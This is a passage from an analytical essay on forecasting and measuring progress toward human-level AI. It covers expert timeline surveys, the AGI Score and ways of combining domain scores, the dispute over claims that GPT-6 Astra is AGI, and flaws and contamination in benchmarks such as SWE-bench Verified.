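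In this example the veteran's wait is about twice the newcomer's. In the 2016 survey it was six times as long (142 years against 24), so acceleration would have to be much sharper to explain the whole gap. AI Impacts suggests that newcomers may also overrate the progress they have seen. Yet Grace and colleagues found that seniority did not predict the dates people gave when asked directly. So the veterans' longer waits may come mainly from the steady-speed formula rather than from pessimism, though a group of eight is too small to be sure.

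### Testing the method on language and grasping

Cardie's and Dollar's answers are now old enough to compare with what machines can do.

| | Language (2013) | Grasping (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Human level at a steady speed | 2093 | After 3994 |
| Human level if speed doubles every 10 years | 2033 | After about 2076 |
| Human level if speed doubles every 5 years | 2024 | After about 2047 |
| Distance covered by 2026 at a steady speed | 33% | Less than 1.6% |

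The 33% for language looks much too low for models that can already pass for people in text conversations. Someone who thinks that truthfulness and deep comprehension make up most of human language ability could defend a lower figure than the fluency tests suggest. Even so, it would be strange to say that two-thirds of the distance remains and will take until 2093 to cover. For language to have reached human level in 2026, progress would have had to double in speed about every six years, so the ten-year doubling time also seems slightly too long.

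Grasping is harder to judge because the distance to human dexterity has no agreed unit. "Less than 1.6%" seems too low for a technology that warehouses already use, but nobody can show that the true figure is 10% or 40%. Dollar never endorsed the formula, which doesn't account for the acceleration he reported.

The two experts got the order right, since language advanced much further than grasping. Husfeldt's answer is less encouraging. In 2017 he put explanation below both, but by 2022 ChatGPT could explain its choice of moves in a computer game, according to judges whose verdicts the blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly*. That is a small part of explanation, and a plausible account of a move may not be the real reason for it. Still, a subfield with thousands of years to go would be unlikely to produce even that within five years.

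### Asking for dates instead

Most surveys ask experts directly for a date instead of calculating one from their estimates of progress. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. It asks about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks some respondents instead when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year in which the combined answers reach a 50% chance.

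| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two dates for 2022 come from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), which gives 2059, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which gives 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate team's survey from late 2019, whose respondents also gave 2060 for machines that can do all or almost all human tasks. Those who had also answered in 2016 moved their date for high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

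The forecast date barely moved for six years, then fell by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between the two. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions were nearly identical in both years, so different wording can't explain much of the drop.

AI Impacts published the latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, only in September 2026, but they are almost two years old and predate nearly all the models in use today. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the results, reports that only about 10% of invited researchers replied. It adds that people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

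This could matter because people at those companies tend to expect faster progress. In an October 2026 survey, 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, *The AI expectations gap*, 2026). More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Anthropic's staff see new systems early, so their views are useful, but they also chose to work at a company that depends on rapid progress. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a similar bias in surveys of AI researchers, since people who are optimistic about a field are more likely to join it.

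The gap between the last two columns of the table is a more basic difficulty. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, so the date for occupations can't logically be later than the date for tasks. Yet respondents in 2016 put it 77 years later, and those in 2024 put it 56 years later. Alexander notes that the question about all occupations came at the end of a list of particular jobs. Perhaps thinking about surgeons and lorry drivers reminded people of difficulties they had overlooked. Hanson's question may have the same effect, because it makes experts think about the subfield whose unsolved problems they know best.

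### How the forecasts turned out

Grace's surveys also include 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Unlike human-level AI, many of these have already happened or failed to happen by the predicted date. Alexander graded the predictions in 2023 with the help of three judges. By his count, the experts' dates in the 2016 survey were too early for six milestones and too late for six. They expected machines to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which he judged exactly right.

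In the 2022 survey, nine milestones arrived before the experts' date and none arrived after it. This doesn't establish a strong bias towards caution, because the forecasts were graded in 2023 and the earliest date on the list was 2024, so none could yet have turned out too optimistic.

The experts' confidence is stronger evidence against their forecasts. They had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. Well-calibrated experts should expect about three such surprises among 32 milestones. Machines had already reached three of the nine before the survey, including a poker milestone that a program met in 2019 and the experts expected in 2027. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached another five. These five are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones, because a single product reached them all.

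The 2016 experts may have been partly lucky. Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard or easy task, regardless of when they are asked. His tables support this. In 2016 the median forecast was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones, and in 2022 it was exactly five years for 16 of them. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. If experts had been judging the technology alone and had learned nothing new, it wouldn't have moved at all.

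The forecasts also depend on how researchers combine the answers. Alexander used the median answer, which gave 2023 for the history essay. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave 2026. AI reached the milestone in 2023, so Alexander's method gave the correct year and the other was three years late. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, so a published date depends partly on the analyst's choices.

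The experts were also poor at predicting the order in which milestones would be reached. In the 2022 survey, the milestones they expected soonest were only weakly correlated with those that machines actually reached, at about 0.1 to 0.2. In the 2016 survey, for example, the median respondent expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best people by mid-2021, and AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, in 2051. Leading models now win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while robots still fold laundry far more slowly than people.

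Experts also changed their minds most about mathematics. Their estimate of when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top journal moved from 2066 in the 2016 survey to 2037 in the 2022 survey. For 2023, VentureBeat reports an estimate of 22 years, or about 2045. Researchers surely didn't see mathematical AI get worse in that year, so the later date probably comes from a different way of combining the answers or a different set of respondents.

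### Whether experts still underestimate progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and skilled forecasters every month, which makes it easier to see whether experts learn from their mistakes. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, expected it in 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

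The Institute also found in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which fits the surprises of 2022. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, and that the public expected less than the experts on 71% of the questions.

However, moving the 2050 date forward by the same proportion would be a mistake. Benchmarks tend to cover abilities that are about to improve, so an expert could underestimate scores every year and still be right about the slower abilities that determine when AGI arrives. The laundry forecast, after all, was too optimistic. Experts also disagree widely about particular achievements, which a median doesn't show. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey that asked how likely AI was to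 solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the panel gave an 81% chance, and another quarter gave only 30%.

### Hanson's case for long timelines

Hanson still defended late dates after large language models became famous. In an undated contribution to *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he gives a median of about 2150 for human-level AI. He says he is very uncertain, but he is "pretty sure" that it won't come in the next thirty years and offers to bet on it. His date is more than two centuries earlier than the 2392 that AI Impacts derived from his survey, so he evidently doesn't take the extrapolation literally.

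One of his reasons is that, in his view, dramatic AI demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950 and people are bad at judging how far machines remain from human level. As a physics student in 1983, he himself read about such demonstrations, concluded that machines were close to human level, and left for Silicon Valley. He argues that the mind feels simple from the inside because introspection reveals so little of its complexity.

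This is a good reason to distrust excitement about a demonstration. It is a weaker reason to discount systems that compete with people on hundreds of unfamiliar tasks under controlled conditions, because nothing of that kind followed the demonstrations of 1983. And if people can't judge the distance, neither can experts who say their field has come 5% of the way, which makes the survey much weaker evidence.

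Hanson's other reason is economic. Total pay is far higher for human workers than for machines, higher for machines than for computers, and far higher for computers than for AI. He would start to worry about AI displacing people once AI's share of this pay became high, but he writes that the share has long been very low and has risen very slowly. Pay has an advantage over any benchmark because customers pay for useful work, regardless of whether a test is saturated.

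But pay can badly understate what a machine can do. Suppose a specialist charged $400 for a report, and an AI system now does the job equally well for $35. The AI's recorded contribution is less than a tenth of the specialist's. Firms also take time to reorganise around a new technology, so AI's share of pay would probably still be low in the first years after machines became able to do most jobs. A rising share would be good evidence that AI can replace people, but a low share is compatible with either a long or a short wait.

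## Combining the domains into one verdict

Experts' estimates and most test scores each cover a single domain, so a reviewer who wants one verdict has to combine them. The reviewer can average across domains, which lets a strength in one offset a weakness in another, or require a minimum in every domain, so that one serious weakness is enough to fail.

Suppose one machine had both of the best scores in the invented example of letters and parcels. It would reach 98% of the human standard for letters (94/96) and 44% for parcels (40/90). The average, 71%, sounds fairly close to human level, while the minimum is 44%. The average is a reasonable summary if somebody else can do the packing. If the job is to address parcels and then pack them, though, a machine that writes well but breaks something in 60% of orders is nearly useless.

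The choice of how to combine the domains usually matters less for people, because their mental abilities tend to go together. Machines' abilities are more uneven, so an average can hide a complete failure in one domain.

### The AGI Score

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 colleagues proposed the AGI Score in *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow, has three levels: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities (such as visual processing) in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities (such as mentally rotating a shape) at the bottom.

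The AGI Score has ten components based on the broad abilities. Each is worth 10 points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

| Component | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
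| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
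| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Compare two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The paper specifies tasks and gives examples, but it doesn't include a fixed set of questions. Anyone can try the tasks on a model and judge the results, using the best tests available at the time. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for developers to train for the score, and the paper also advises testers to reword questions in case a model has seen them. But two careful testers could reach different totals.

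The points within each component also involve judgement. Planning a sequence of actions is worth only 1 point out of 100, the same as using a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. GPT-5 scored 0 out of 4 points for avoiding made-up facts, but *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude models of the time made up facts far less often and were approaching the human rate. A Claude model might therefore have earned some of those points.

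The table includes no human scores. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree implies. Many well-educated adults would presumably score lower, so the gap between GPT-5 and a typical one may be smaller than 43 points.

In August 2026 the project's page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Nobody seems to have published an AGI Score for a 2026 model, so the 57% describes AI in the summer of 2025.

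### What one zero does to the total

The AGI Score is the arithmetic mean of ten components. A geometric mean multiplies the components and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 57%, but its geometric mean and its minimum are both 0% because it scored zero on memory storage.

*A Definition of AGI* warns that the total can mislead. A system could score 90% overall with no memory storage, and would suffer from a kind of amnesia. The paper therefore recommends publishing the ten component scores along with the total. The choice of rule for combining the scores makes no difference at 100%, because a system can average 100% only by getting full marks on every component. Below 100%, different rules give different estimates of how far the system is from human level.

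Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise that uses a whole family of means. If s₁ to sₙ are the component scores, each member of the family is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, becomes the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the minimum as p falls without limit. For the machine that copies letters and packs parcels, the results are 71%, 66%, 61% and 44%. Fourati averages over all values of p from −1 to 1:

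coherence score = ½ ∫ Mₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1.

The result for GPT-5 is 24% using Fourati's total of 58%, or about 23% using the published total of 57%. The last column below shows the result if GPT-5 gained 3 of the 10 points for memory storage and nothing else changed, a case Fourati also considers.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 3 points for memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 57% | 60% |
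| Coherence score | 7% | 23–24% | 54% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The same small improvement adds 3 points under one rule and 54 under another. If a lack of memory cripples a system, the larger jump describes the improvement better. But under the second rule, a dispute over three points on one component can decide whether a model seems nowhere near human level or more than halfway there.

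The coherence score is partly arbitrary too. To avoid multiplying by zero, Fourati replaces every zero with a ten-thousandth of 1%, which is why the paper reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 although the strict figure is 0%. A floor of 1% would raise the coherence score from 23% to about 36%, even though the tests can hardly distinguish a true score of 1% from zero.

Fourati argues that 24% is realistic because it is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak support, because Claude Opus 5 had scored about 90% on those puzzles by July 2026, and few people would conclude that it was 90% of the way to general intelligence.

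The results of strict rules also depend on how the list divides up abilities. If storage and retrieval were one memory component, as they are in DeepMind's list of faculties, GPT-5 would score 4 out of 20 for memory. The geometric mean of the nine components would then be 54% instead of zero, with no change in the model. Finer divisions would lower scores. Seven of GPT-5's ten components contain at least one narrower ability on which it scored zero, so taking a geometric mean within each component would reduce all seven to zero. The arithmetic mean is much less sensitive to such choices, which is a good reason to keep reporting it.

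### Whether a workaround counts

A strict minimum is also hard to defend as a definition of general intelligence in people. A blind adult would get few or no points for visual processing, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. They may rely on hearing, touch and memory instead.

Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of similar substitutions by machines, which they call "capability contortions". Their main example is a model that makes up for having no lasting memory by keeping a very long record in its context window. They object that this takes a lot of computation and breaks down when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. The objection is sound, but it has little force against a workaround that succeeds.

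According to the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an experimental feature to its programming tool Codex that lets the model keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier windows. Some of the storage tasks only require recalling something like a shopping list from an earlier conversation, and a system with good notes could probably pass them. Others require applying a person's preferences consistently without a reminder, which is much closer to what current agents find hard. Testers would therefore have to decide whether notes count before they could say whether the storage score is still zero.

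### Two extrapolations from the same table

The total score rose by 30 points in the 2.4 years between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, or 12.5 points a year. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take another 3.4 years, and the score would reach 100% near the start of 2029.

The components give a very different answer.

| Component | Points gained | Points missing | Full marks at the same rate |
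|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 4 | 0 | Reached by 2025 |
| Mathematics | 6 | 0 | Reached by 2025 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | 3 | Late summer 2026 |
| Auditory processing | 6 | 4 | Early 2027 |
| General knowledge | 1 | 1 | Early 2028 |
| Visual processing | 4 | 6 | Early 2029 |
| Working memory | 2 | 6 | Late 2032 |
| Speed | 0 | 7 | No date |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 0 | 6 | No date |
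| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 10 | No date |

Three components didn't improve at all, so the formula can't give them a date without dividing by zero. If they never improve, the total can't exceed 77%. The extrapolation to 2029 doesn't account for this. It also depends on the total continuing to rise at the same speed, although 10 of the 30 points gained came from reading, writing and mathematics, where GPT-5 already has full marks.

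Neither calculation is a forecast, because both rest on two models. Another 10 of the 30 points came from vision and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked, and adding a missing sense is a one-off gain. A zero rate is equally unreliable, because progress can start suddenly. On-the-spot reasoning also stood at zero in 2023 and had 7 points two years later.

Khoja (a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*) and Hiscott instead ask what kind of advance each component needs. They expect ordinary research and engineering to be enough for nearly all of them. For instance, models' scores on part of a spatial reasoning test rose from 43.8% in May 2024 to 70.8% in August 2025, compared with a human average of 88.9%. They found much less progress on judging whether the events in a video are physically possible, where the best models did only slightly better than chance. They think only memory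 storage needs a breakthrough, perhaps as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models.

Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later, undated note to the same essay, he writes that newer models have made him more confident. The 95% threshold prevents a high average from hiding a very weak component, because a system with full marks on nine components would still need more than half the points on the tenth. But it is very hard to predict when a breakthrough will happen, so these probabilities are mostly one informed person's judgement about memory.

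### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

How to reach a verdict became a public dispute in September 2026. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the beginning of an AGI era. He was more direct in an interview quoted in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026): "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He was replying to the head of the company that had built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, and his post mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra (The Next Web, 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, replied with a complaint of "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*).

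Huang benefits if people believe him, and Marcus wins a bet if AI falls short of a set of milestones by the end of 2027. Since both men have a stake, their motives are little help in judging Astra.

The complaint about definitions is fair. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. His September post didn't mention that definition. An analyst told Roytburg that such a company remained hypothetical until a person with an AI model, or an agent alone, had built one. It would also be an odd test, because most well-educated adults never found a billion-dollar company, and a narrow product can earn billions without being intelligent.

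### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, a research association, responded on 10 September by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Some require much more than chatting. To pass the Wozniak Coffee Test, a machine must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nilsson's Employment Test requires it to do jobs that people are paid for. In the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it.

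AGI Society found evidence on several of the relevant abilities, but nobody had tested Astra directly on others. It lists Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and scores that OpenAI published, including 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business tasks that run across several programs. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it cites evidence from earlier GPT models, which is reasonable background but not a result for Astra.

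The Society applies this distinction to OpenAI's proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra helped to formalise and check it. A verdict on Astra therefore can't include the internal model's mathematical ability.

Comparing AI with humans in each domain produces a long list of tests, with no agreed way to combine them. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS, the Australian Computer Society, that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test. If he is right, every verdict will need a rule for combining scores from different tests.

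### Eight tasks out of ten

One proposal in the comparison does have a rule for combining the domains. In their bet, made at odds of 10 to 1, Marcus and Miles Brundage chose ten tasks and treated success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, was optimistic about AI progress. As in the AGI Score, no task requires physical action.

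Marcus, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, sorts the tasks by difficulty:

- Four are things one might expect of an ordinary adult, such as following the plot of an unfamiliar film and knowing when to laugh, or learning a new video game within hours.
- Two require the ability of a human expert.
- Four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. They include writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

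A person who could do all the ordinary and expert tasks would score six, two short of a pass. They would also have to do two of the tasks at the limit of human ability, so almost nobody alive would pass. Very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, yet Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the well-educated adult of *A Definition of AGI* concrete.

Forrester, a research and advisory firm, makes a similar objection. It notes that Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI* and then answered Huang with a list of tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence than AGI. The firm believes that AGI is here but barely competent, and that critics keep raising the standard.

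The objection is right about how difficult the list is, but it doesn't show that Astra is AGI. Eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, and fewer than eight would leave the question open. Marcus could have made his point without the harder tasks, because the AGI Score requires full marks on all ten components and nobody has shown that Astra gets them.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

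Some of the dispute is about facts. ARC Prize scored Astra at 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The figures for made-up answers differ even more. According to Live Science, OpenAI's internal tests found a rate of 4.2%, while the testing company Artificial Analysis found 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI briefly changed its published figure to 2.0%, then restored the original. The two tests presumably use different questions and count errors differently. Running them on the same terms would show how much of the gap comes from those differences. The result would matter for the AGI Score, which gives 4 points for avoiding made-up facts.

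Better tests wouldn't settle the remaining disagreement over what counts as AGI. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treats generality and level of ability as separate questions. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general even though they could barely express themselves, so he thinks AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, another researcher interviewed there, wants a system that learns far more from far less data, so he isn't impressed by high scores from a model trained on most of the internet.

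| Standard | What it requires | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Generality at any level | AGI, like much earlier models |
| Forrester | Generality with bare competence | AGI |
| Huang in March 2026 | Creating a $1 billion company | Not shown |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | Not shown |
| AGI Score | Full marks on ten components | Not scored |

Some evidence in the dispute is about expected economic growth rather than Astra's abilities. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AGI should show up in real interest rates, because faster expected growth raises them by roughly the same number of percentage points. Growth of 10% a year would mean real rates near 10%, and market rates are far lower. But investors could accept that Astra matches people on every test and still expect slow growth, for instance because firms take years to reorganise. Halperin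 also described spending three hours supervising a model while it moved his music playlists from one service to another. That model was GPT-5.6, so this is weak evidence about Astra, but such failures can easily go unnoticed in an average over domains.

Testers could learn a lot by scoring Astra on the ten components, once with its saved notes and once without, and publishing every subscore. If it still scored zero on memory storage, Forrester would have to explain why a system that can't remember last week's instructions counts as even barely competent. Agüera y Arcas could accept that score without changing his mind, because his standard sets no minimum score.

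## What scores by domain leave out

Every rule for combining domain scores depends on the scores being sound. A reviewer could have Astra's results on all ten components and still misjudge its distance from human level, because a test called "reasoning" may measure something else or its answer key may be wrong.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test of long division measures long division well but mathematical ability poorly. If researchers call it a test of "mathematical ability", readers will think the scores mean more than they do.

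Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticize ImageNet and GLUE in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They think any fixed set of questions for "language understanding" leaves out most of the subject, and that the choice of questions is partly arbitrary. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in the children's book that inspired their title. The museum, visited by the Sesame Street puppet Grover, claims to contain everything in the world, but it has rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

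GLUE's designers began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues. They dropped tasks with awkward licences or formats, and tasks that left models too little room to improve. The eight or nine that remained don't cover pragmatics (how meaning depends on the situation) or test negation properly. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words built for another purpose. About 45% of the pictures in the 2011 version came from the United States, and about 2% came from China and India together. Yet when DeBERTa passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, Microsoft called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

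Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks for tasks with a clear practical purpose, such as transcribing speech. For broader abilities they suggest other methods, such as searching for inputs that break a system or removing one component at a time to see what it contributes. They discuss claims about a single ability, such as vision, rather than AGI, but their objection seems even stronger against a total score that covers ten abilities.

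Two case studies can't show how common the problem is. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, cut the list to 2,189 with a keyword search, and used a language model to reduce it to 522. A team of 29 experts then chose 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models, and recorded how each one defined, tested and scored the ability in question.

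| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reported uncertainty or ran a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the papers, 78.2% gave a definition, and researchers widely agree on 52.2% of those definitions, so only about 41% of the papers had a definition that most of the field would accept. Two-thirds of the papers gave no human comparison, so a reviewer would have to test people before using those benchmarks to measure the distance to human level.

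A benchmark's choice of questions can also make its scores misleading. Some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a good score on these problems wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

The review's percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that AI companies publish without peer review, so it provides little information about the newest benchmarks.

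A test whose name overstates what it measures can still support a narrower claim. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, but its validity is in doubt when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. A reviewer can likewise replace "above human level in language" with "above crowd workers on these ten tasks".

Definitions of human-level AI name broad abilities such as planning, but tests measure narrower tasks, so the reviewer has to argue from the narrow results to the broad ability. Psychologists support such arguments with two checks. Scores on a planning test should correlate strongly with scores on other planning tests, and less strongly with scores on, say, vocabulary tests. The second check is hard to apply to language models, because a newer model usually beats an older one at nearly everything.

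### Errors in both directions

A test with an accurate name can still produce wrong scores. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes every test without seeing the tests. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI included it.

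OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were to blame. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

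- In 35.5%, the tests demand details that the description doesn't mention. One set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for extra features. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, while its tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% have miscellaneous faults.

About 82 of the 500 problems are therefore close to impossible to solve from the description alone, so the practical maximum score is about 84%. The scores near 100% that Stanford HAI reports are somewhat suspicious, because a model could hardly score that high without information the descriptions leave out.

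GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required, which it apparently remembered from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce parts of some official fixes or problem descriptions. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed some, although another model checked for that. OpenAI published examples rather than rates, so the audit doesn't show how much contamination raised any model's score.

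Faulty tests lower a score, and contamination raises it. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 problems, and 31 of those passes come from remembered details of faulty problems. It has solved 369 of the 418 sound ones, or 88%, so its official 80% is too low. But if it also remembered the fixes to 50 of the sound problems, it may have been able to solve only 319 by itself, or 76%, which would make the official score too high.

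OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then withdrew the advice. AI agents supervised by a researcher had flagged 200 of the tasks as broken, and software engineers had flagged 249, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

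If every broken task were impossible, no model could score above 73% by the agents' count or 66% by the engineers'. The best model passed about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Some broken tasks have tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes, but the agents put only about 30 tasks in that category and the engineers about 69. The model must have passed other broken tasks too, perhaps by guessing an unstated requirement or using memorized details of the project.

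Tests that reject correct answers lower every model's score and make progress seem to stop early. Contamination makes progress look faster than it is, because it tends to increase as problems and solutions spread online.

A poor harness can hide much more ability than a faulty answer key can, as VISTA showed on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. *Schema* (2026) reports similar gains on those games, from at most 20.2% to at least 86.1%. *Twin* (2026) found that even an off-the-shelf coding harness raised one model's score from 7.8% to 61.1%. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, unless the testers have tried hard to get a higher score.

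Researchers can find and fix many of these errors, and OpenAI notes that AI models now make finding them much cheaper. Errors of ten or twenty points also matter less for roughly estimating the distance to human-level AI than for ranking two models. They can easily reverse a claim that a machine has just passed people, but they wouldn't close a gap of 50 points.

### Skill and the ability to gain skill

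In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that even perfectly accurate scores would measure the wrong thing. He says developers can give a program skill at a known task by building in knowledge of the task, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by supplying enough examples. His extreme case is a program that stores every situation it has met along with a good response, then handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With unlimited data it could master any video game, but this would make it no better at anything else.

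A person can't gain skill that way, because nobody is born knowing chess. Like Bostrom, Chollet therefore treats high skill as better evidence of general ability in a person than in a machine.

He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already has into new skills, over a stated range of tasks. In simplified form, each task on which the system reaches the required skill contributes

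generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system starts with, experience is what it encounters while learning, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond that experience. Suppose two people with no relevant knowledge reach the same level of French, one after 100 hours and the other after 400. The first is four times as efficient. If the first person already spoke Italian, their priors are larger and the advantage shrinks. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, so Chollet designed the ARC puzzles as a practical substitute.

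Chollet accepts comparing machines with people, though he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, for example, but bad at finding the longest one, and they can hardly handle shapes in four dimensions. Since no system is good at every possible task, he thinks intelligence can only sensibly be measured over the range of tasks humans do.

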